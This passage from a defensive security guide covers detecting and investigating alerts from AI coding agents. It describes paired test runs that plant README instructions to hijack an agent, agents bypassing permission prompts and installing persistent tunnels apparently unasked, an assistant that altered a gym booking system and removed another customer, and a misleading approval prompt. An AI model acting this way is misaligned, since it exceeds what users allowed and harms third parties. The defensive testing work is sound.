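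Hernández and Lo Prete say they tuned the rules on real workloads but give no false-alarm rates. They call behavioural profiles of normal agent activity promising but still difficult, so the four rules cover only a small part of what could go wrong. For example, a hijacked agent that adds a flaw to the code it was supposed to edit would trigger none of them.

Other activity may never reach the operating system in a recognisable form. In *SentinelOne’s Chris Corde On Why Traditional EDR Is ‘Flying Blind’* (Alspach, 2026), Corde, the chief product officer of SentinelOne, said that ordinary EDR tools cannot see agents that work inside other platforms. His company sells security software, so he has an interest in the claim, but it fits the earlier finding that some tool calls start no process.

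### What CrowdStrike's volumes show

The invented company could ask an analyst to look at every alert because there were only 40 a week. CrowdStrike's *2026 Threat Hunting Report* (2026) describes a much larger operation. Between July 2025 and June 2026, CrowdStrike's threat hunters, who search customers' records for signs of intrusion, worked with 7 trillion events a day. Their systems reduced these to more than 14 million daily leads, or signs that might deserve investigation. Over the year, the team sent customers about 36,000 notifications and alerts.

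At 14 million a day, CrowdStrike collected about 5.1 billion leads in the year, so it sent roughly 7 notifications per million leads:

36,000 ÷ (14,000,000 × 365) ≈ 0.000007

This figure shows that a lead is a far weaker signal than an alert meant for a person to read. It is not the share of leads that were real attacks, because one notification can draw on many leads and hunters can miss an attack. CrowdStrike can collect so many leads because automated systems group and rank them before a hunter looks at any. A company that stores weak hits without grouping and ranking them will only accumulate data.

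Even a rule that detects a real attack technique can produce mostly harmless hits. After somebody published a working exploit for the Linux flaw CopyFail in April 2026, about 94% of the related events that CrowdStrike saw in the first 24 hours came from people testing it. The remaining events included an attack on a Ukrainian government body by a group that CrowdStrike links to Belarus, which a team would have missed if it had dismissed all the rule's hits as testing.

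CrowdStrike's figure for AI agents is harder to interpret because the company words it differently across its publications. In its press release, CrowdStrike (2026) wrote that leads triggered by agents "grew at 2.5x the rate" of those triggered by people, which describes growth. In a blog post, CrowdStrike (2026) wrote that agents now surface "2.5x more threat leads" than manual activity, which describes quantity. In the full report, agent leads are "tracking at 2.5x the rate", which could mean either.

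The difference matters when planning staff or storage. If agents produce 2.5 times as many leads as people, they account for five of every seven leads from the two groups. If agent leads are only growing 2.5 times as fast, their share could still be tiny. For example, agent leads might rise by 50%, from 1,000 to 1,500, while leads from people rise by 20%, from 1 million to 1.2 million.

Expert Insights' *AI Agents Now Trigger Risky Endpoint Behavior* (2026) treats the figure as a quantity, dates it to the first quarter of 2026 and concludes that agents have overtaken people as the leading source of risky behaviour on company machines. That conclusion would not follow if the figure measured growth. Under either reading, the figure doesn't show how many attacks involve agents, because leads also include a lot of harmless activity.

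### Testing a rule with paired runs

A company should check a new rule or exemption against both harmless and malicious activity. Past alerts help identify common harmless patterns, but they contain few attacks. In the invented case, 13 weeks of records would include 520 hits, of which only two or three would be malicious. Even if the proposed exemption matched none of those, it might still match the next malicious one.

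A team can fill this gap with paired runs. Each pair consists of a harmless run and a malicious run that are as similar as possible except for the feature that makes one of them malicious. For the download rule, a pair could look like this:

1. **Harmless run.** On an isolated test machine, a tester asks Claude Code to set up a project. The project's README links to the Python installer on python.org.
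2. **Malicious run.** The tester uses the same machine image, agent version and request, but the README tells the agent to download a program from an unfamiliar server. The team controls that server, the program does nothing harmful, and any credentials on the machine are fake.

If the rule fires on both runs in a pair, it is reacting to something they share, such as the use of `certutil`. The team should also include pairs with different causes, such as an install script that starts the agent. Some malicious runs should match the exemption as closely as possible, for example by using a server whose name contains "python.org".

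Results are easier to interpret if the team counts pairs. Suppose it runs 20 and gets these results:

| Rule fires on | Number of pairs | What the team learns |
|---|---|---|
| The malicious run only | 14 | The rule distinguishes the two runs |
| Both runs | 4 | The rule relies on something the runs share |
| Neither run | 1 | The rule misses this attack |
| The harmless run only | 1 | Something unrelated triggers the rule |

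The rule caught 18 of the 20 attacks but also fired on 5 of the 20 harmless runs. It fired on the attack and not on the harmless run in only 14 pairs. The four pairs in which it fired on both runs are the best place to start tuning.

A malicious run tests the rule fairly only if the agent attempts the download. The model may ignore the planted text, or Claude Code's own classifier may block the command. The team should record these runs separately, since counting them as misses would make the rule look worse than it is. A script that performs the same actions without a model can test the rule's logic every time, while runs with a real agent show whether the activity looks as the team expected.

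**Tests should be repeated with varied timing.** One of the two agents that Canale and Soulis detected in only some of their runs connected to its model service at regular intervals. The scanner also ran on a regular schedule, so it kept checking at nearly the same point in the agent's cycle. It detected the agent only if its third scan began less than about 26 seconds after the run started. Starting scans at random moments gave a fairer measure. Timing matters most for tools that check at intervals, but it can also affect rules that link events within a fixed time window.

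**What starts a test can affect its result.** An AI coding agent ran Canale and Soulis's tests, and in an early run their detector linked a test program's MCP server to that agent. The link was correct, because the agent was an ancestor process, but it distorted the experiment. They fixed this by starting each program through a short-lived launcher, which left the program with no running ancestor. That fix doesn't suit a rule that uses process lineage, because it removes the evidence the rule depends on. The team should start tests of those rules from a terminal or editor, as a developer would.

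Test conditions should stay the same across runs. Canale and Soulis recorded the Windows build and the exact versions of the detector and its catalogue for every run, and their scoring program would not combine runs where these differed. For an agent rule, the team should also record the agent's version and permission mode. Otherwise, the effect of an update halfway through the test could be mistaken for an effect of the new rule.

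Once the team has used a pair to correct a rule, that pair is no longer a fair test of the rule. The team can therefore set aside a third of its pairs before tuning and test the rules on them only at the end. If one of these pairs leads to another change, the team needs a new pair to replace it.

Small tests leave a lot of uncertainty even when the results are perfect. If a rule catches all n attacks in a test, the highest miss rate that is still plausible, at 95% confidence, is

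1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 20 attacks this is about 14%, so a rule that catches all 20 could still miss one attack in seven. The formula also works for false alarms, where n is the number of harmless sessions. Showing that a rule fires on fewer than 1 in 1,000 harmless sessions would take about 3,000 of them without an alert, far more than a team is likely to stage.

The team can get those sessions from its own developers by running the rule silently until it has covered enough of them. This measures how often the rule fires in ordinary work, while the paired runs measure whether it catches attacks. Before switching a rule to blocking, the team should also check that developers have another way to do any harmless work it flagged.

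The team should save the pairs and rerun them when an agent changes substantially. The set should also include harmless software that has triggered false alerts before. In Intezer's data, the genuine, signed installer for the Claude desktop application triggered an alert called "Ransomware Operations detected". Old rules need the same check, since the PowerShell rule that Sophos tightened was more than five years old. A review date on each exemption, like the one in the python.org example, makes somebody check whether the pattern still occurs and is still harmless.

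## Deciding a single alert

Even a well-tested rule gives an analyst only a probability that something is wrong. Someone still has to decide whether a given alert is a real threat, often before all the evidence is in. Elastic's investigation of a developer's Mac is a useful case because it turned up a lot of evidence without reaching a verdict.

### Four days on one Mac

Elastic found the machine on July 23, 2026, through two searches. One started from a domain with a poor reputation on VirusTotal, which a process running under a coding agent had contacted. The other started from a group of behaviour alerts, including one for persistence created through an AI tool. Alerts on the machine had begun three days earlier.

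On July 20, Elastic's software classified two VPN programs, pritunl-client and later wireguard-go, as malicious files, which Elastic accepts can be noise.

On July 21, a shell ran a Python script called `mcp_clean_landers.py` from the temporary folder. The script made encrypted requests to an analytics service, and their format suggests it was fetching data, not sending it out. The same day, the basic file command `cat` touched a file in Claude Code's project memory, where the agent keeps notes for later sessions. Elastic's simplest explanation is that the agent was updating its own notes through a shell. An analyst should still read that file in case somebody planted an instruction there.

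On July 22, the number of processes starting beneath AI tools jumped, which mainly helps with timing.

The serious activity came on July 23:

1. **Fewer approvals.** Claude Code sessions ran with permission-bypass options such as `--allow-dangerously-skip-permissions`, which by itself only makes the bypass mode available.
2. **Logins to a temporary public address.** A shell beneath the agent requested a login page again and again until it responded. It then sent a user name and password, downloaded a summary and picked out a figure for spending. A similar command at a second address picked out figures for spending and ads. The addresses came from localhost.run and Cloudflare Quick Tunnels, free services that give a program on a laptop a temporary public address.
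3. **A tunnel to a local service.** The session started `cloudflared`, Cloudflare's tunnel program. The laptop opens a connection to Cloudflare, which passes visitors' requests back through it, so nobody has to change the firewall. Elastic's records lacked the command's arguments, so it reconstructed the command from typical use. Elastic's software also flagged a copy of ngrok, another tunnel program, in the project folder.
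4. **Background jobs.** Commands beneath the agent wrote and loaded several LaunchAgents with the same vendor and application name, ending in words such as `server`, `tunnel` and `watchdog`. The watchdog ran every 60 seconds. Another command then requested the public login page to check that it still worked.

Elastic also saw searches of the process list. In this sequence, they looked more like checks that related services were running than attempts to find security software.

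### Two readings of the same records

In the harmless reading, a developer had built a dashboard of advertising spending and wanted to open it from elsewhere. The repeated requests checked whether the tunnel was up, the login was a test, and the background jobs kept the link working.

The other reading is that somebody was using a trusted agent to gain lasting access to the laptop, or to log in to a service that wasn't theirs. Malware also contacts a server repeatedly until it gets an answer, and free tunnels make it hard to see who is at the other end. The script printed the Russian word for "check", which Elastic says seems to point to a particular kind of attacker, but a coding agent working for a Russian-speaking developer might well print the same word.

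Elastic did not rule out either explanation. An analyst with access to the machine and the developer could look for evidence that fits one much better than the other.

| What to check | Fits a developer's dashboard | Fits an intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| Where the login address led | Back to the same laptop, through a tunnel it had opened | To somebody else's machine |
| What was listening on the published port | An app from the developer's own project, with a history of edits | A remote-control program, or a file that appeared shortly before the tunnel |
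| The session record | The developer asked for a public link that stays up | Nobody asked, or only a text that the agent read asked |
| The LaunchAgent files | They start the app and its tunnels | They start an unrelated program or download code |
| Visits through the tunnel | The developer's phone or a known colleague | Unknown addresses, especially with large downloads |
| The password | A test account for the dashboard | A company account, or one the developer doesn't recognise |

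The login address is the best place to start. Tunnel programs usually print their public address on launch, so it may appear in the session record as the result of a tool call. If that address matches the one in the login command, the password went out to the tunnel service and back to the same laptop. The analyst has to repeat this check for each tunnel, because one harmless tunnel doesn't explain a login through another.

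The reputation of the tunnel service's domain isn't enough to decide whether the activity is malicious. Many unrelated people, including some attackers, share these domains, so a warning about the domain may have nothing to do with this laptop. Elastic recommends recording that the destination is a free tunnel service before giving weight to such warnings.

Both readings may be partly right. The developer may have asked for a dashboard, and the agent may have decided on its own to publish it and install the jobs, which would be overreach in the table of verdicts. Or the developer may have asked for all of it without the company's permission. Even if there was no intruder, an internal dashboard was reachable from the internet, and the EDR had recorded the password from a command line. The team would therefore need to close the tunnel and change the password.

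### Putting numbers on the signals

When an analyst calls a case "probably fine", nobody else can check how they weighed the signals. Writing down rough numbers lets others see the assumptions. The numbers in this example are invented.

The calculation uses odds, the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it isn't. Each signal has a likelihood ratio, which is how much more often it appears in malicious cases than in harmless ones. A ratio of 20 means that the signal is 20 times likelier if the activity is malicious, and a ratio below 1 makes malice less likely. The analyst multiplies:

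odds after the signal = odds before the signal × likelihood ratio

Suppose 1 alert in 200 from a rule is malicious, like the invented download rule before anybody tuned it. The starting odds are 1 to 199. The analyst then finds an unexplained destination, with a ratio of 20, and persistence, with a ratio of 10:

(1 ÷ 199) × 20 × 10 ≈ 1.0

Odds of 1 mean a probability of about 50% that the activity is malicious. The session record then shows a request from the developer that covers both the destination and the background job. If such a request is one tenth as likely in a malicious case as in a legitimate one, the odds fall to about 0.1, or a probability of about 9%.

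A user's request is useful evidence that activity is legitimate only if it covers the suspicious steps. A hijacked session also begins with a genuine request, so "fix the dashboard's colours" would appear about as often in malicious cases as in harmless ones. Its likelihood ratio would be close to 1, so it should barely change the odds.

### When two signals are partly one

Multiplying the two ratios assumes that the signals are unrelated within each group, so that a harmless session with an odd destination is no more likely than any other harmless session to install a background job. That assumption is poor in Elastic's case, because anyone who publishes a dashboard through a tunnel has a reason to install a background job that keeps the tunnel running.

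Invented counts illustrate how much this matters. Out of 100 malicious alerts, 80 have an unexplained destination, 50 have persistence and 40 have both. Out of 10,000 harmless alerts, 400 have an unexplained destination and 500 have persistence. These counts give likelihood ratios of 20 for an unexplained destination and 10 for persistence.

If the two signals were unrelated among harmless alerts, about 20 of the 10,000 would have both. Suppose the real number is 100, because developers who set up tunnels often set up jobs to maintain them. Both signals appear in 40% of malicious alerts and 1% of harmless ones, so together they multiply the odds of malicious activity by 40, not 200. Once the analyst knows about the destination, finding persistence only doubles the odds.

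| Evidence | Probability if the signals are unrelated | Probability if they usually occur together |
|---|---|---|
| Unexplained destination and persistence | About 50% | About 17% |
| The same, with a matching request | About 9% | About 2% |

The error grows with each related signal. The repeated login requests, the password, `cloudflared`, the ngrok file, the LaunchAgents and the process searches could all follow from one decision to publish an app. If an analyst gave each of these six signals a modest ratio of 5 and multiplied the ratios, the resulting probability would be about 99%.

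The best way to estimate a joint ratio is to count how often the signals appeared together in past harmless alerts and in the team's malicious test runs. If there are too few cases, the analyst can ask how surprising the second signal would be to someone who already knew the harmless explanation for the first. A LaunchAgent that restarts a dashboard's tunnel would hardly be surprising, but one that copies the browser's saved passwords would be, so it should get almost its full weight.

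### What each action costs

To decide whether to act on an alert, the team has to consider the probability that the activity is malicious and compare the cost of acting with the cost of waiting. Suppose a missed theft would cost the company $500,000. If the activity is harmless, isolating the machine (cutting it off from the network) would cost $20,000 in lost work, and pausing the agent would cost $500. These smaller costs count only when the activity is harmless, because the team would have to act anyway if it were malicious.

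Let p be the probability of malicious activity, L the loss from a missed theft and C the cost of acting against a harmless session. If the action would prevent the theft, it pays when

p × L > (1 − p) × C, which is the same as p > C ÷ (C + L)

For isolation, the threshold is 20,000 ÷ 520,000, or about 3.8%. For pausing, it is 500 ÷ 500,500, or about 0.1%.

| With a matching request | Probability | Average cost of leaving the machine connected | Average cost of isolating it |
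|---|---|---|---|
| Signals treated as unrelated | About 9% | About $45,700 | About $18,200 |
| Signals treated as linked | About 2% | About $9,900 | About $19,600 |

So the same alert leads to isolation under one assumption but not under the other. An analyst who multiplied the ratios without checking the assumption would have taken a developer offline over legitimate work on a dashboard.

Pausing the agent is worth its cost in both rows. If a pause would certainly stop the theft, isolating the machine would waste money even at 9%, because the $500 pause would give the same protection. The isolation threshold matters when pausing the agent leaves something else running. In Elastic's case, background jobs could keep a tunnel open without the agent. If pausing removed half the expected loss, also isolating the machine would be worth its cost above about 7.4%. The team can also unload the background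 job and block the tunnel's address without isolating the machine, which should cost little.

The starting probability and the costs can matter as much as the signals. In Intezer's data, 0.02% of AI-related alerts were real. If a rule's alerts were real at that rate, the two linked signals would raise the probability to about 0.8%. A matching request would lower it to 0.08%, and a pause would then cost slightly more than it would be expected to save. The loss also depends on the machine. If a laptop held only test keys and a theft would cost $20,000, isolation would be worth its cost only above a probability of 50%.

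These numbers are too rough for automated decisions, but the team can use them to choose what to investigate next. Here, it would check whether the tunnel and the jobs belong to the same task, because the answer could change its response.

### Pausing without destroying evidence

While the case is open, the team wants to stop further harm without losing evidence or breaking legitimate work. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre advises that containment should be reversible and stop ongoing harm first. AI Investigations' *First Hours*, a June 2026 playbook for incidents involving AI agents, similarly recommends the mildest step that stops the harm. Its publisher describes it as a first version that is "not yet battle-tested".

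The playbook recommends suspending an agent rather than killing it, on the grounds that killing it destroys the context it was working from, which is often the only record of why it acted. This is less of a problem with Claude Code, which saves its prompts and results to disk as it goes, than with a home-made agent that may save nothing. On macOS and Linux, `kill -STOP` followed by the process number freezes a process and keeps its memory. Microsoft's free PsSuspend tool does this on Windows.

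Freezing the agent's process doesn't freeze the processes it started. The analyst should freeze the agent first, so that it can't start anything new, and then every process below it. Some of the agent's work may be elsewhere in the process tree, such as sessions under Claude Code's background supervisor, servers whose original parent has exited, and jobs that `launchd` runs. macOS can be set to restart a LaunchAgent's process after it is killed, so the team has to unload the job itself.

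Pausing the session can also cause problems. A paused database change may hold locks that block other people, and a remote service may drop the connection, so resuming the session won't always work. The team should quickly tell the developer that the pause is deliberate, or the developer may restart the agent.

### Saving the session records

The team should copy the session records before it interviews anybody or cleans up, because the developer's account can change them. *Lab Notes* (2026), a forensic analysis of Claude Code's session logs, recommends collecting the folder `~/.claude/projects/` and the file `~/.claude/history.jsonl`.

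Other agents store their records elsewhere. IRFlow's *AI Query History and AI App Artifacts*, the documentation of a forensic tool, lists these places, among others:

- Gemini CLI keeps chats under `~/.gemini/tmp/`, in a separate folder for each project.
- Cursor keeps agent transcripts in `agent-transcripts` folders under `~/.cursor/projects/`.
- GitHub Copilot keeps its chats in VS Code's own storage, in folders named `chatSessions`.

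A second copy of the session transcript may exist outside the machine. The Hacker News' *Securing Claude Code* (2026) reports that since August, company administrators have been able to get transcripts of local Claude Code sessions through Anthropic's Compliance API. The API doesn't cover local hooks, configuration files or activity with other companies' models, so it can't replace the copy from the laptop, but comparing the two can reveal edits.

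The team should record a hash and the time in UTC for every file it copies. *First Hours* also recommends noting the exact model and program versions immediately, because providers update models without announcing it.

Investigators need to be careful how they inspect the project. The SANS Internet Storm Center, which publishes security warnings, describes malware that can run when someone merely opens a downloaded repository in a tool that reads its configuration files. It notes that this can happen to a security engineer investigating the incident or an AI agent asked to take a look. A plain text viewer on an isolated machine is safer than the team's usual editor.

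### Revoking credentials in the right order

If the agent could have read a key, the team has to assume that somebody may have copied it. *First Hours* recommends revoking the agent's credentials at the service first, because this stops the agent from acting while leaving its process intact. That is good advice for an agent that has gone too far by itself, but it can be disastrous if certain malware is on the machine.

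Akamai, an internet security company, describes malware that leaves a background job holding the stolen token. If the victim revokes the token, the job deletes their entire home folder. According to the SANS Internet Storm Center, the job installs itself as a macOS LaunchAgent or a Linux systemd service and keeps its files in `~/.config/gh-token-monitor/`. Infinum's *When Revoking a Token Wipes a Machine* adds that the job checks GitHub every 60 seconds for 24 hours. Infinum, a software company, held off on revoking tokens and told its staff to do nothing until it understood the malware.

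The watchdog on Elastic's Mac was also a LaunchAgent that ran every 60 seconds. Elastic's evidence suggests that it only checked whether a web page was up, but an analyst can't tell this from its name or schedule. The analyst has to read the job's file and the program it starts. A safer order is therefore:

1. Pause the agent and everything it started.
2. Copy the session records and, if there is time, the rest of the home folder.
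3. List the background jobs that appeared or changed during the period in question, read them, and unload any that nobody can explain.
4. Revoke the credentials.
5. Check that the old credentials no longer work.

The team should revoke the token as soon as the job has stopped, because waiting out the 24 hours would leave a thief able to use it. If somebody is already using the token elsewhere, the team may have to revoke it immediately and accept the risk to the home folder.

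The fifth step matters because, as the security company Reco warns, refresh tokens and cached sessions can survive an incomplete revocation.

The team also has to choose which credentials to revoke, and there may be dozens. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reports that the ChainDrop malware collects data including SSH keys, npm and GitHub tokens, Kubernetes credentials, `.env` files, shell histories and the logins of AI coding tools. While the case is undecided, the team can start with credentials that the EDR shows the session opening, then those that give access to production. Test keys can wait unless the evidence of an attack gets stronger. If a live service depends on a key, the team should create a replacement before revoking it, since an outage could do more harm than leaving the old key active a little longer.

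The team should check Claude Code's hooks before anybody starts the tool again. Akamai reports that the malware also used the session hooks to keep itself running, so a new session could bring it back.

### Asking the developer

The developer may be able to explain in one minute what the analyst can't work out from the logs. The analyst should phone the developer or meet in person, because an intruder who controls the laptop could read or answer a chat message. *First Hours* recommends interviewing people early, separately, and if possible before they have read the agent's output.

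"Was this you?" invites a yes. So does "Did you set up a tunnel for your dashboard?", because it supplies the innocent explanation. For Elastic's case, better questions would be:

1. What were you working on that Thursday, and what did you ask Claude Code to do?
2. Which apps were running on your machine, and who wrote them?
3. Could anybody reach them from outside? Who had the link, and how long was it supposed to work?
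4. Whose user name and password did you use for testing?
5. Did you start the agent yourself, and did you change how it asks for approval?
6. What had you installed that week, and which new projects had you opened?

The analyst can check nearly every answer against a record. For example, if the developer says a colleague had the link, the app's log should show visits from that colleague. The last question covers opening projects because a developer whose machine was infected with the malware SANS describes could truthfully say they had installed nothing.

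The developer's answer is good evidence of what they wanted and whether they were at the keyboard, but weaker evidence of what the agent did. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), a government security agency, discusses a news report about an AI assistant asked to book gym classes. The assistant changed the booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the gym allowed, and removed another customer from a waiting list. The user could truthfully have said "I asked it to book a class", but never approved either step.

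A developer who remembers approving a harmless edit may also be wrong about which file the agent changed, because the approval prompt can be misleading. ITPro's *Flaws in some of the most popular AI coding tools* reports on research by the security company Wiz into symbolic links, files that point to other files. In one test, Claude Code noted in its reasoning that a link led to its own settings file, then asked the user only whether to edit `project settings.json`. Anthropic did not accept this as a vulnerability because the user had trusted the folder and approved the edit, but Claude Code has resolved such links since version 2.1.173. There is no evidence that attackers have used the flaw.

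A developer who is misusing the agent will also say yes, so a yes with no support in the records should count for less than a request that the developer typed before the alert. If the invented ratio for a bare yes were one quarter instead of one tenth, the 17% from the linked signals would fall only to about 5%, which is still above the 3.8% threshold for isolation. The recorded request brought it down to 2%.

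A clear no is stronger evidence, because few people forget publishing an app to the internet. If a no were five times as likely in malicious cases as in legitimate ones, it would raise the probability of malicious activity from 17% to about 50%. A no still doesn't prove an intrusion, since the agent may have set up the tunnel on its own, or the developer may be denying it out of embarrassment about breaking a rule. It helps to tell developers from the start that they will get into far less trouble for admitting to an unapproved tunnel than for falsely denying it.

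Even if the user truthfully confirms that they approved all of the activity, the team still has to ask the data's owner whether the company allowed it.

### When a language model investigates

A language model can read a long process log much faster than a person can, and companies increasingly use models to investigate alerts. In *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations*, Anand, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works. Their benchmark, AuditBench, has 51 scenarios from Windows and Linux machines. They recorded 25 in their own lab and took 26 from a public data set released by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Five of the harmless DARPA scenarios were false alarms that an existing detector had actually raised.

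In one of four tasks, the model received an alert's logs and had to decide whether they showed an attack. The researchers split long logs into pieces. They counted an attack as found if the model flagged any piece of its logs, and counted each flagged piece of a harmless scenario's logs as a separate false alarm.

| Model | DARPA attacks found | Harmless DARPA pieces flagged | Lab attacks found | Harmless lab pieces flagged |
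|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 5 of 5 | 12 of 145 | 5 of 5 | 3 of 21 |
| GPT-5 mini | 5 of 5 | 12 of 145 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 21 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 5 of 5 | 24 of 145 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 21 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 of 5 | 115 of 145 | 5 of 5 | 18 of 21 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 of 5 | 116 of 145 | 5 of 5 | 18 of 21 |

The two Gemini models found every attack, but they also flagged about 80% of the harmless pieces. On the DARPA data, a "malicious" verdict from Gemini 2.5 Pro would multiply the odds of an attack by at most about 1.25, which would hardly change the analyst's estimate. The same verdict from GPT-5 would multiply the odds by up to about 12. Both figures are generous, because an alert with several pieces gives the model several chances to raise a false alarm, and five attacks are too few to show how often each model would miss one.

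Anand and colleagues examined the 19 false alarms that at least four models shared. In 18 of them, the models relied heavily on the names of files, scripts or tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro called a scheduled task named `clear_logs` the "most damning evidence" in one harmless scenario. In 17, the models pointed to the sequence of events, such as one program starting another. Coding agents often write throwaway scripts with blunt names, like the `decrypt_wp_pass.py` that Sophos saw, and start long chains of shells. None of the harmless lab scenarios involved a coding agent, so the study didn't measure how many more false alarms agents would cause, but these errors suggest that the number could be large.

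Most false alarms across the four tasks (350 of them) were each raised by only one or two of the five models, and the researchers suggest combining several models to filter them out. More specific prompts also reduced false alarms in most cases, often with no drop in detected attacks, so a team could tell the model which agents the company uses and what they normally do.

*HIDBench* (Sun, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on finding attacks in system logs. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 kept a fairly steady balance between correct and false alarms as the logs got harder. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1 were among the models classed as over-sensitive, and Gemini flagged up to 4.5% of harmless items in one data set. The researchers conclude that the models available at the time suit triage and investigation better than primary detection. The models they tested are no longer current, and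 some newer ones raise fewer false alarms.

But a model can also dismiss real attacks. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) gave GPT-4.1 agents 1,247 alerts, of which 225 came from an attack. The agents had to search a log system for evidence, then dismiss each alert or pass it to a person. The paper tested five ways of organising the agents' work, and under each one the agents dismissed at least 40.4% of the attack alerts. The same model raised too many alarms in HIDBench, so whether a model over-alerts or misses attacks depends partly on the task and on how it gets its evidence.

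Many of these mistakes came after searches that found nothing. An agent that searched step by step dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when none of its searches returned a record, and 30.3% when at least one did. Asking an agent to review its own decision led to more mistakes. With one method, the review corrected 16 wrong decisions but changed 79 right ones to wrong.

Tsegai and colleagues then built a system in which one agent proposes a verdict, another challenges it, and a third decides. The system dismisses an alert only if it has positive evidence of harmless activity or has completed enough of the investigation. It missed 3.1% of the attack alerts and sent 18.4% of all alerts to people. However, they designed it after studying failures on the same 1,247 alerts, and almost all the attacks were scans of web servers. They did not test it on coding agents.

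The rule about dismissals is sensible for human analysts too. A search that finds nothing lowers the odds of malicious activity only if it would probably have found something had the activity been malicious. If the EDR doesn't record what the agent's own process sends, finding no upload in the EDR's records has a likelihood ratio close to 1.

Suppose the investigation of the credentials alert in the VS Code example is now complete. The test output contained only an ordinary "access denied" error, and nothing the agent had read told it to open the credentials file. The analyst's closing note could look like this:

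```
Alert        10:14:33  cat read ~/.aws/credentials, under claude
Program      Claude Code; file hash matches Anthropic's manifest
Request      10:13     "fix the failing upload test"
Agent read   "access denied" from npm test; no outside instruction
Afterwards   no later command used the keys; no background jobs;
             cloud log shows no use from an unknown address
Gap          EDR does not record what the agent's own process sends
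Verdict      minor overreach: a narrower check was available
Action       replaced all keys in the file; gave the test its own key
```

The line about the gap shows the next analyst where the evidence was thin. If somebody tries one of the old keys from an unknown address next month, the team should reopen the case and start with that gap.
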